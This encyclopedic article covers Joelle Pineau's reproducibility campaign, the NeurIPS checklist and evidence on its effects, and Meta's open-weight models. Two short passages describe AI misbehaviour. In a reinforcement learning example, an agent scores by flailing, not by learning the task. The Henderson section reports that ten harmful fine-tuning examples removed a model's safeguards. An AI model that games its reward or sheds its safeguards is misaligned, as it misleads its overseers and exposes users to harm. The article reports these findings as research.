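# Joelle Pineau's influence on machine learning research norms, and her critics

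## Pineau's career, her students and the problem of results that could not be repeated

Joelle Pineau is a Canadian computer scientist at McGill University who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data and experience. For about a decade she has pressed her colleagues to report experiments fully enough that other people can repeat them. That effort led to a reproducibility checklist in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. At Meta, where she ran the research lab FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), she became the public face of the company's decision to let anyone download its Llama language models. The University of Ottawa gave her an honorary doctorate in 2026 and described her in its notice, *Joëlle Pineau*, as an influential voice on reproducibility and open science. Her critics say the openness she defended also served Meta's commercial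 interests.

Pineau earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004 and went on to McGill, where she co-leads the Reasoning and Learning Lab. She joined Meta, then called Facebook, in September 2017 to lead a new FAIR lab in Montreal, according to Hemmadi's *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* (2025). She kept her professorship. She told University Affairs, in *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, that she split her time evenly between the two jobs for some years and later spent about 80 per cent of it in industry. In 2023 she took charge of all of FAIR. She left Meta at the end of May 2025, writing that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", Fortune reported in *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). That August she became the first chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company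 that builds language models for businesses.

Pineau was working on unreliable results before Meta employed her. She wrote two papers on the subject with McGill students, dated March 2016 and September 2017, and both list McGill as her only affiliation.

A machine learning model consists of a recipe for turning an input into an output and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the model, a program tries it on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The weights usually start out random, and training involves chance in other ways too, such as in the order of the examples. A computer produces this randomness from a starting number called the random seed. Repeating a run with the same seed, code and machine should give the same result, but changing the seed may change the result.

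Researchers compare trained models on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with a standard score. A result is reproducible if someone else can get similar numbers from the same data and code. When a developer releases a model's weights (open weights), other people can run and modify the model, but they can't repeat the training without the training data and code.

### One algorithm that looked like two

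Nature's *This AI researcher is trying to ward off a reproducibility crisis* traced Pineau's campaign to her frustration at trying to recreate other teams' results. Results are hard to recreate in her own specialty, reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent learns from the data its own behaviour produces rather than from a fixed set of examples, so a lucky or unlucky start can shape everything afterwards. By 2017 the field was growing fast, and papers were reporting very different scores for the same standard algorithms.

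Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) investigated why results could not be repeated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. Peter Henderson was a master's student at McGill, and Pineau was one of the paper's six authors. The team tested four published algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated bodies that must learn to move. These were the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, a walker and a swimmer. The score, or return, is the total reward the agent collects in one attempt.

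In one experiment, they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. They then divided the runs into two groups of five, averaged each group and found that the two learning curves diverged. A t-test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same source, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means chance alone should produce a gap that large fewer than twice in a thousand tries. Although both curves came from the same algorithm, anyone who saw the plot without its caption would conclude that it compared two algorithms and that one was better.

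The p-value doesn't show how often this happens, though. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will show a much larger difference than others. The experiment shows that five runs per group *can* mislead this badly. This was worrying because papers of the time often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few out of a larger number. A lab could run its new method and the old one five times each, and publish a difference caused by the random seeds.

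Seeds were only part of it. The team also changed other things, mostly one at a time:

- **The code.** Three groups had written their own versions of TRPO. On HalfCheetah, with the same settings, the inventors' version averaged 1,939, a version from a research toolkit called rllab averaged 834, and OpenAI's averaged 205, with a standard error of 256. The last figure is hard to tell from zero. The versions differed in details that papers often left out.
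- **The size of the network.** PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. On Hopper the same change took it from 2,790 to 61. The authors note that a larger network may need other settings changed along with it, so this isn't evidence that large networks are bad. It does mean that a careless choice can sink a rival's method in a comparison.
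- **The reward scale.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Yet in one of their examples DDPG failed to learn when the constant fell below 0.01.

The choice of task mattered as much as any of these. The team's average returns, from the same default settings throughout, were:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
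| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The ranking on HalfCheetah is the reverse of the ranking on the other three. A paper that promoted DDPG and showed only the HalfCheetah results would mislead readers even if all its numbers were correct. An agent can also get a respectable score without learning the task. On Swimmer, it can collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming.

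Henderson and colleagues recommended many runs with different seeds, confidence intervals, significance tests and, above all, full reporting of settings, code and evaluation methods. They declined to name a correct number of runs. Several of these recommendations appeared on the NeurIPS checklist two years later. Their evidence comes from four algorithms of one family on simulated movement tasks. That is narrower than the paper's reputation might suggest, and it does not bear directly on other areas such as image recognition.

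Riashat Islam, Henderson, Maziar Gomrokchi and Doina Precup, another McGill professor, had already written a workshop paper on the same question without Pineau, so the line of work was not hers alone. The 2017 paper is still cited, for example in *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But citations are weak evidence of changed habits, since an author can cite a warning about random seeds and still run experiments with only three.

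### A score that meant very little

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) addressed poor measurements in chatbot research, a problem that repeating the measurements does not fix. Pineau was the last of the paper's six authors, and Ryan Lowe was her doctoral student.

Researchers had borrowed their scores for chatbots from machine translation. The most common one, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in a system's reply also occur in a reference reply that a person wrote. This is reasonable for translation, since two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but good replies in a conversation vary far more. In the paper's example, one speaker suggests going to see a movie, and the reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active. A system that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing gets a BLEU score of zero, even though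 its answer is also good.

The authors asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings agreed too little with the others'. Each volunteer saw five replies to each of 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support. Of the five replies, one was picked at random, three came from different systems and one came from a person. The authors then checked whether the automatic scores ranked replies as people did, using a correlation in which 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation.

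On the Twitter conversations, the best automatic score, a version of BLEU that looks at single words and pairs, had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. On the Ubuntu conversations, no automatic score had a correlation with the human ratings that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the same scores, those that compare word meanings rather than exact words, could still separate newer systems from older ones with tight error bars on both datasets. A researcher who watched only those scores would have seen clear, repeatable progress but had little reason to think that users could notice it. Running more seeds and releasing code would not have revealed the problem.

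The study is small, with twenty conversations per dataset, raters from one department and one reference reply per conversation. Liu and colleagues also offered no replacement. The following year Lowe, Pineau and others tried to build one, a model called ADEM that learned to predict human ratings, and the paper won an award at a leading language conference. Lowe later advised people, on the homepage *Ryan Lowe*, not to use ADEM to evaluate dialogue systems and linked to an account of its limitations.

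### Henderson after McGill

Henderson moved to Stanford for a joint degree in law and computer science and kept writing papers with Pineau. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) extended the complaint about missing details to electricity use. They drew 100 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019 and found that 45 reported running time in some form, 46 named the hardware, one measured energy use, and none gave a figure for carbon.

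The authors suspected that the bother of measuring was part of the reason, and wrote a tool to do it. The tool reads the power drawn by processors and memory during an experiment, scales it up for overheads such as cooling, and multiplies the result by the carbon intensity of the local grid:

emissions = measured energy × overhead factor × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity ranges from about 820 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal to 24 for hydroelectricity, so moving the same job to another region could cut its emissions by a factor of up to 30. The paper's own experiments used 24.3 kilowatt-hours and emitted about 8 kilograms. In the image classifiers tested, the number of arithmetic operations, a popular shortcut for estimating computing demands, often failed to track energy use. The paper also linked energy use to reproducibility, because when papers leave out details, other groups use electricity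 trying to recover them.

Uptake of emissions reporting looks modest. In *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, Castaño (2023) studied the largest public site for sharing models and found that the proportion of models reporting emissions had stalled.

Since then Henderson's work has moved towards law and safety. He was lead author of "Foundation Models and Fair Use", which the Copyright Society describes as examining how language models use copyrighted works. He is now an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Princeton CITP's *Peter Henderson* describes his research programme as aligning machine learning, law and policy. He has also studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. In 2023 he and his colleagues found that ten harmful examples were enough to undo the safeguards of an OpenAI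 model, and that even harmless examples could weaken them. The result matters for open-weight models because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. His more recent questions include how to keep agents aligned when they explore on their own over long periods, according to *Peter Henderson*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme in AI safety.

Pineau and David Meger jointly supervised Peter Henderson's master's degree, and Pineau and Henderson co-wrote the reinforcement learning paper, the energy paper and a 2024 paper on open foundation models. In the Stanford profile *Peter Henderson*, he wrote that he was "lucky enough to be advised" by Meger and Pineau and that he was interested in reproducible and sustainable research practices, but he did not say that their supervision led to this interest. Pineau's influence on the energy paper is easy to infer because she co-wrote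 it. Her only documented link to his legal and fine-tuning work is that she once taught him.

### Lowe after McGill

Lowe joined OpenAI in November 2019, while finishing at McGill, and became one of the leaders of the project behind InstructGPT. The project aimed to fix a problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which continued text and did not reliably follow requests. Fortune (2022) reported that if GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

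*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), with Lowe as last author, described the remedy. People wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

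Pineau supervised Lowe and wrote dialogue papers with him, but any influence of that work on InstructGPT is a guess. Lowe's homepage names her as his supervisor and as a co-author of five of its six selected publications, but does not discuss her influence. The 2016 paper had argued for human judgement over word counts and suggested training a model on people's ratings. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step also used PPO, one of the four algorithms whose fragility Henderson had measured. A closer precedent is the 2017 work of Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who trained agents on human comparisons and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

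Lowe's career is a mixed example of spreading openness. OpenAI published the InstructGPT method in detail but kept the weights of its main models to itself, so outsiders could learn how the training worked but could not repeat it. Arize AI's *ChatGPT and InstructGPT* calls InstructGPT the precursor to ChatGPT. Lowe later moved to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to find out what people value and how to align AI with it.

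The evidence of a common project is firmer in 2019. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe complained that researchers are more open about the flaws of their old papers among friends than in print, and launched a website where they could acknowledge them publicly. A NeurIPS workshop followed that December. Lowe, Bengio and colleagues' *Retrospectives* lists Pineau, Henderson and Koustuv Sinha, a McGill doctoral student, among the organisers. The resulting report, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues' *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020), has Sinha, Henderson and Lowe among its authors but not Pineau.

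Sinha and Pineau were the two reproducibility chairs of NeurIPS 2019, posts the conference had just created. Their slides from the meeting, *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2019), also credit Jessica Forde, Hugo Larochelle, Vincent Larivière and Philippe Vincent-Lamarre as collaborators.

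## The reproducibility checklist and code policy at machine learning conferences

In 2019, NeurIPS tried to make published results easier to reproduce by asking authors to release their code, requiring them to fill in a checklist about their experiments, and inviting volunteers to reproduce the results of accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how each part worked and what the organisers learned.

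### The 2019 programme

The NeurIPS programme chairs drafted the code policy and the board approved it. It applied to papers that introduced a new algorithm and tested it in experiments. NeurIPS expected researchers to release the code for these papers by the camera-ready deadline in October, after acceptance decisions, but didn't enforce this. Researchers could release a rewritten version of their code instead of the one they had run. They could also withhold private data or commercial software that the code relied on, as long as they explained what was missing.

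Authors had to complete the checklist twice, with the submission and with the camera-ready version, answering yes, no or not applicable to each item. The items for experiments included the range of settings tried, the exact number of runs, error bars, the computing hardware, and links to code and data. Henderson, Pineau and their co-authors had found many of these details missing from reinforcement learning papers. Theoretical claims had their own items, such as a complete proof. The organisers borrowed heavily from the journal Nature's checklist for the life sciences.

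Pineau had started the challenge a year earlier, at ICLR 2018, where most participants were students doing it as the final project of a graduate course. At NeurIPS 2019, people from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 of their reports went through review. Most reports described which of a paper's claims could be reproduced, and how closely, and they rarely gave a simple verdict.

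### What the organisers measured

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. This is the programme's best-known result, but it has no control group. ICML had no such checklist in 2019, and 67% of its accepted papers came with code. It did have its own code policy, which was more direct than that of NeurIPS because it told authors that easy availability of code would count in the decision. The 74.4% figure is also self-reported. About 40% of authors reported providing code with their initial NeurIPS submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers.

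In the survey after the review period, reviewers said in 5,298 responses that a paper had come with code, in 2,255 that they had looked at the code, and in 1,315 that it had helped with their review.

The checklist was less well received, with 34% of reviewers calling the answers useful. Oddly, authors claimed to define their measures and statistics clearly in 87% of submissions, yet marked error bars as "not applicable" in 36%. Error bars show how much a result varies from run to run, which readers need to know if the choice of five random seeds can make one algorithm look like two different ones. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so theory papers can explain at most a quarter of the "not applicable" answers.

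Reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code and to papers for which they found the checklist useful. Neither result is strong evidence of a benefit, because careful authors probably write better papers and also fill in forms more carefully. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they "do not have concluding evidence" that the programme improved the quality of papers, and they listed the accuracy of the checklist answers among the open questions.

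### How the rules spread

Other conferences copied the idea. AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML did so in 2023, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). ICLR adopted only an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. The conferences still differ in how strict they are. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reported that AAAI's checklist counts towards the decision on a paper, while IJCAI does not ask for code if reviewers think the description is good enough.

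In natural language processing, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) traced the NAACL 2021 conference's reproducibility checklist to work by Pineau's group and a 2019 paper by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. The field's current checklist, the Responsible NLP Research checklist, grew out of the NAACL checklist, the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and another on the responsible use of data. A large share of its 23 questions concern ethics and social impact.

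NeurIPS has also tightened its own version of the checklist. It now rejects papers without a checklist before review, publishes the answers with the paper, and asks for a one- or two-sentence justification for each answer, according to the instructions at the back of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors may still answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that error bars would require too much computation.

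The reproducibility challenge began as a side event and published its best reports in ReScience, a small journal. In 2023 it moved to a better-known journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), and in 2025 it held its first in-person conference, at Princeton. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* confirmed that the challenge would be an official track at the December 2026 conference in Sydney, and credited Pineau with launching it. However, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* described the move as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the track, and the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a language-processing workshop, named the challenge as an inspiration for their own 2026 version.

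### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website, launched in 2018, that linked machine learning papers to code and collected their benchmark scores in public tables. Anyone could add an entry, including people who had implemented someone else's method. Facebook acquired the site in December 2019, when Pineau was one of the heads of its AI lab. In April 2020, the site introduced a checklist of what a code release should contain so that others can use it. In *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), Facebook AI wrote that the code checklist built on Pineau's checklist and that NeurIPS had made it part of its 2020 code submission process.

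There is little evidence of an effect on the code itself. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined the public repositories, or online folders of project code, linked from papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Only 39.2% of those from ICML 2024 had one of the two standard files that list the other software the code needs to run, though a few more may have listed it in a different file. NeurIPS asks for these files in its advice to authors, yet repositories linked from its papers included them no more often than those from ICML or ICLR.

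When Facebook bought Papers with Code, a shared record of the field, the promise was that it would stay a "neutral, open and free resource". Pineau, the company's research chief, argued for open science, but the company failed to keep the site going. It disappeared in mid-2025, at about the time she left. López-Moreno and colleagues reported that the loss included old benchmark tables and many links between papers and independent versions of their code, not all of which can be recovered. The model-sharing site Hugging Face took over part of the idea, but it accepts scores only for models that are publicly available on its own site, which excludes many of the results that Papers with Code listed.

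### Did the rules cause the change?

Coakley and colleagues have made the largest attempt to answer this. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to read 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. For each of the roughly 52,000 papers with experiments, the model recorded whether the authors had documented seven things, including code, data and hardware. The team checked 160 papers by hand and found the model was right about code 93% of the time.

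The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the rise began years before any checklist. To test for an effect, the authors fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist or guideline and another to the years after. If the rules had sped things up, the second line should be steeper. These are the slopes for NeurIPS, in percentage points gained per year:

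| Documented item | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| Experiment setup | −0.80 | 3.06 |
| Dataset splits | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| Software dependencies | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 |

Open code became more common at almost the same rate before and after the checklists were introduced. Across all five conferences, the slope became steeper in 15 of 35 cases, fewer than the half expected by chance (p = 0.84). Coakley and colleagues concluded that the checklists had not systematically improved documentation, and that both the rules and the better habits may have come from a wider movement towards open science.

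Hardware is the exception, with a gain of 11.74 points a year, or almost 60 points between 2019 and 2024. It is hard to think of a better explanation than a compulsory form with a hardware question. Hardware is also about the easiest item to fix, since authors need only add a sentence naming their processors. At NeurIPS, five of the seven slopes became steeper, all but those for code and data, which take real work to release. I would not rely heavily on that pattern, since five or more out of seven would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

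The slope test would also miss a single jump in 2019 caused by the code policy, because the jump would fall between the two trend lines and leave both slopes unchanged. The organisers' own figures, which rose from under 50% to 74.4% in one year, look like such a jump. For ICML, the "after" line uses only two years. So the study makes it unlikely that the rules sped up code sharing year after year, but it can't rule out a one-time increase.

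### The 64% estimate

Coakley and colleagues also estimated that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They use "reproducible" in a wider sense than Pineau, to mean that independent researchers following a paper's documentation would reach the same conclusions. They did not rerun any of the papers. They took two success rates from a 2025 replication study that one of them, Odd Erik Gundersen, had led: 86% for papers that shared code and data, and 33% for papers that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the former group and 27% in the latter:

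0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The remaining 9% used private data and add nothing to the total. The 86% and 33% come from small samples, six papers out of seven and five out of fifteen. If one more of the seven had failed, the estimate for 2024 would drop from 64% to about 55%. Standard 95% confidence intervals for such small samples run from roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with data alone. Using both lower bounds in the formula gives an estimate of 35%, and using both upper bounds gives 78%.

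The paper describes the estimate as highly uncertain. It also applies the same two rates to every year, so the whole increase comes from more papers sharing code and data. The estimate would still have risen if the code had become sloppier over the decade.

### Signs of a fall in 2025

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, reported that code sharing has started to fall. They covered ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV from 2021 to 2025. They tried to download each repository and had a language model check its contents, rather than only looking for a link in the paper. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. ICCV meets every other year, so its earlier figures are for 2023.

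| Conference | Training or test code, 2024 | 2025 | Training code, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline at all five conferences. That is too strong for the broader measure, which fell by one or two points at three of them and by seven at ICCV, and rose slightly at ICML. Training code did become less common at all five, and it matters more for reproducibility, because test code only lets other people run a model the authors have already trained. The steep drop at NeurIPS is less certain, because the number of repositories the team could not download there jumped from 858 to 2,067 in a year, and some of those links may never have led to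 the paper's own code.

These levels are far below the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found for 2024, mainly because Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned a link to code, whether or not the link worked. At ICML 2024, Hicsonmez and colleagues found a likely code link in 78% of papers, could download a repository for 56%, and found actual code for 44%. Some repositories held only a short introductory file. The studies also covered different conferences, and Coakley and colleagues left out theory papers, but these were only 6% of papers in 2024, so including them would lower the 69% to no less than about 65%. The two studies don't contradict each other on the trend either, because the earlier one stops in 2024.

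### Objections and replies

Critics of checklists complain that authors just tick the boxes. Jinnath and Zhao tested this on 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that published its authors' checklist answers. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty, very brief or otherwise poor, and 6% of all checklists contradicted themselves. They also cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which some authors had given the same answer to every question. Defenders usually reply that a checklist still prompts honest authors to report what they would otherwise have forgotten, and the hardware figures at NeurIPS are consistent with this. Jinnath and Zhao want a minimum word count for explanations, though this could make poor explanations longer without improving them.

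In 2024, NeurIPS tried having a language model comment on authors' checklist answers. In one example in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the model's comment on error bars mostly repeated the author's claim and added that someone would need to check it against the paper.

A related worry is that the rules burden authors. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) accept that checklists and manual checks help, but argue that these take too much effort to work at scale. They propose describing experiments in a format that computers can read. Pineau and colleagues pointed out that submissions to NeurIPS rose by nearly 40% in 2019, so the new rules had not deterred authors. That is a weak reply, because the field was booming and few researchers would skip its leading conference over a form. Wolter and Veeramacheneni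 have a better reply for at least part of the work, which is that a single command generates the list of software that most repositories lack.

Companies often have commercial reasons to keep code private, so the 2019 policy let authors submit a rewritten version and leave out proprietary components. Pineau and colleagues noted that many industry authors did release code. Coakley and colleagues found no overall gap in documentation between papers with industry authors and purely academic ones, but academic papers were still more likely to have open code at all five conferences in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues criticize this secrecy, arguing that if a paper explains enough for competitors to rebuild the method, hiding the code gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value.

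Releasing code is also of limited use when nobody else can afford to run it. Pineau and colleagues answered in 2020 that other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and BERT, Google's language model, within months. Those groups were well funded, so their example is little help to a university lab. The organisers of the ICML 2026 Agent Repro Challenge, in which participants used AI agents to reproduce papers, gave out 750 slots of free computing credit. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a smaller check, in which authors would hand over their training logs, the model's outputs and the scoring script, and a reviewer would recompute the scores without training anything. In a small trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a long one. The check would catch scoring errors but not faked outputs.

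Raff and Farris (2022) object in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that releasing code can make science worse, because people run the code instead of working out whether the paper's explanation is right. Their main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Its code did not follow the steps in the paper, and nobody documented this publicly for six years. Without the code, they argue, other researchers would have failed to rebuild the method from the paper, and its authors would have had to correct the paper.

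Pineau and colleagues had already conceded that released code may contain mistakes and that rebuilding a method from its description is valuable, but they argued that having the code makes a result much easier to check. The word2vec case supports them to some extent, since nobody could have spotted the mismatch without the code. If the code had stayed private, researchers might have blamed themselves for their failures or dropped a method that worked. Raff and Farris admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment to settle the matter. They wanted conferences to keep allowing code but stop treating it as proof of reproducibility, and to create tracks for studies of reproducibility itself. In 2026, NeurIPS is trying out a track that accepts such studies and that grew out of Pineau's challenge.

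## Meta's open models and what others built on them

A university lab that can't afford to train a large language model can still study one if the developer releases the weights. Meta released the weights of four models between May 2022 and July 2023, namely OPT, Galactica, Llama and Llama 2. Pineau helped run the company's AI research throughout, but she is not an author of any of the four models' papers.

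### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta built OPT to match GPT-3, which outsiders could use only as a paid service. The largest version, OPT-175B, is the same size as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for OPT-175B, and the licence ruled out commercial use. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the models, and the team also published its code and a training logbook.

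The logbook was unusual because it recorded changes made during training. Over two months on 992 processors, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the training error shot up, the team resumed from an earlier point and adjusted the weights in smaller steps. Papers generally leave such changes out, partly because testing the effect of each one would cost too much. Few labs could train a model this large ten times with different seeds, so a log of the one run is about the best record other researchers can hope for.

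Zhang and colleagues thanked Pineau, among many others, for supporting the project inside Meta. Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), named her as one of its advisers on responsible conduct. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022), she said she expected researchers to build on the model and to "pull it apart" to find its flaws.

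Sameer Singh, a language model researcher at UC Irvine, thought the training notes might be more useful than the model. Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-model group EleutherAI, also welcomed the notes but told IEEE Spectrum that releasing the model on request "falls short of truly open". By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied for access and 668 had it, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Meta gave priority to applicants with previous publications and an institutional email address, which favoured established researchers.

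### Galactica

Galactica followed in November 2022. The team behind Papers with Code trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta opened a public demo. Users soon showed that it wrote fluent but false science, and Meta closed the demo after three days. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code stayed available.

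Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed people who had misused the demo. Ross Taylor, one of the developers, later blamed the launch, saying that his eight-person team was overstretched and had put out a demo of an unrefined model without checks (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Pineau's documented involvement with Galactica is an explanation she gave a year later. She told VentureBeat (2023) that it was a research project, that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it, and that it should have come with a guide to responsible use. She also said the model made up fewer things than other models, but the article gives no figures.

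### Llama and the leak

Meta designed the first Llama, released in February 2023, to be cheap to run. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on much more text than was usual for their size, which costs more in training but saves money with each use. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single processor, whereas OPT-175B needed 16.

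Researchers again had to apply, and the licence again ruled out commercial use. When asked why there was a form, LeCun cited the "vitriol" over Galactica. A week after the release, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Pineau said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta filed takedown requests but told Reuters that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers, Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

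People adapted the model within weeks. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and another user turned it into a chatbot that others prompted to produce hate speech. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a variant that could run on a phone, Mondaq reported. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

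The leak makes it harder to credit this early burst of work to Meta's policy, or to Pineau. Meta had chosen a controlled release, and some of the people who built on Llama could do so only because the model leaked. It isn't clear how many. The developer of the hate-speech chatbot said he had obtained his copy legitimately.

### Llama 2 and the handover

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use but kept some restrictions. Zuckerberg backed open releases partly because he expected outside developers to build an ecosystem that would benefit Meta, according to heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta*. In *Building Connections Through Open Research*, a 2024 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Pineau said that Zuckerberg and his leadership team strongly supported the commitment to openness.

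By then, Meta was publishing less detail about training. The first Llama paper listed each data source and its share of the total but had no logbook like OPT's. The Llama 2 paper described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, credits Pineau and FAIR with the first two Llama models and reports that GenAI, a product group, then took over. The handover probably began earlier, since the Llama 2 paper lists GenAI as its authors' affiliation. FAIR had little part in Llama 3 and later models.

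More than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta within six months of its publication. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French company Mistral with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. Mistral released its own open-weight models, so FAIR's expertise spread even where nobody reused Llama's weights. Meta deserves only limited credit for this, because many of the researchers had left after a fight with another Meta team over computing power.

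### How widely people used Llama

Pineau said in the 2024 interview that thousands of people had built derivatives of Llama, many of them in academic labs, for example by fine-tuning it for new languages. The available counts support her. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Mistral's models were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama led in the second half of 2024, peaking at 44% in August, but had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had reached 69%.

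Llama's share of academic use has also fallen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used trained classifiers to find 157,446 scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research. Among the papers that compared several model families, Llama appeared in 58.7% in 2024 and 41.3% in 2026. Papers that used only one family are a better guide to what researchers choose when they need a single tool.

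| Model family | Total downloads | Share of papers comparing families, 2026 | Share of papers using one family, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942 million | 62.1% | 22.0% |
| Llama | 476 million | 41.3% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 128 million | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Mistral | 124 million | 12.1% | 0.8% |

The download totals run to March 2026 for Qwen and Llama and to January 2026 for the other two. They measure use only roughly, because automated software tests download small models repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

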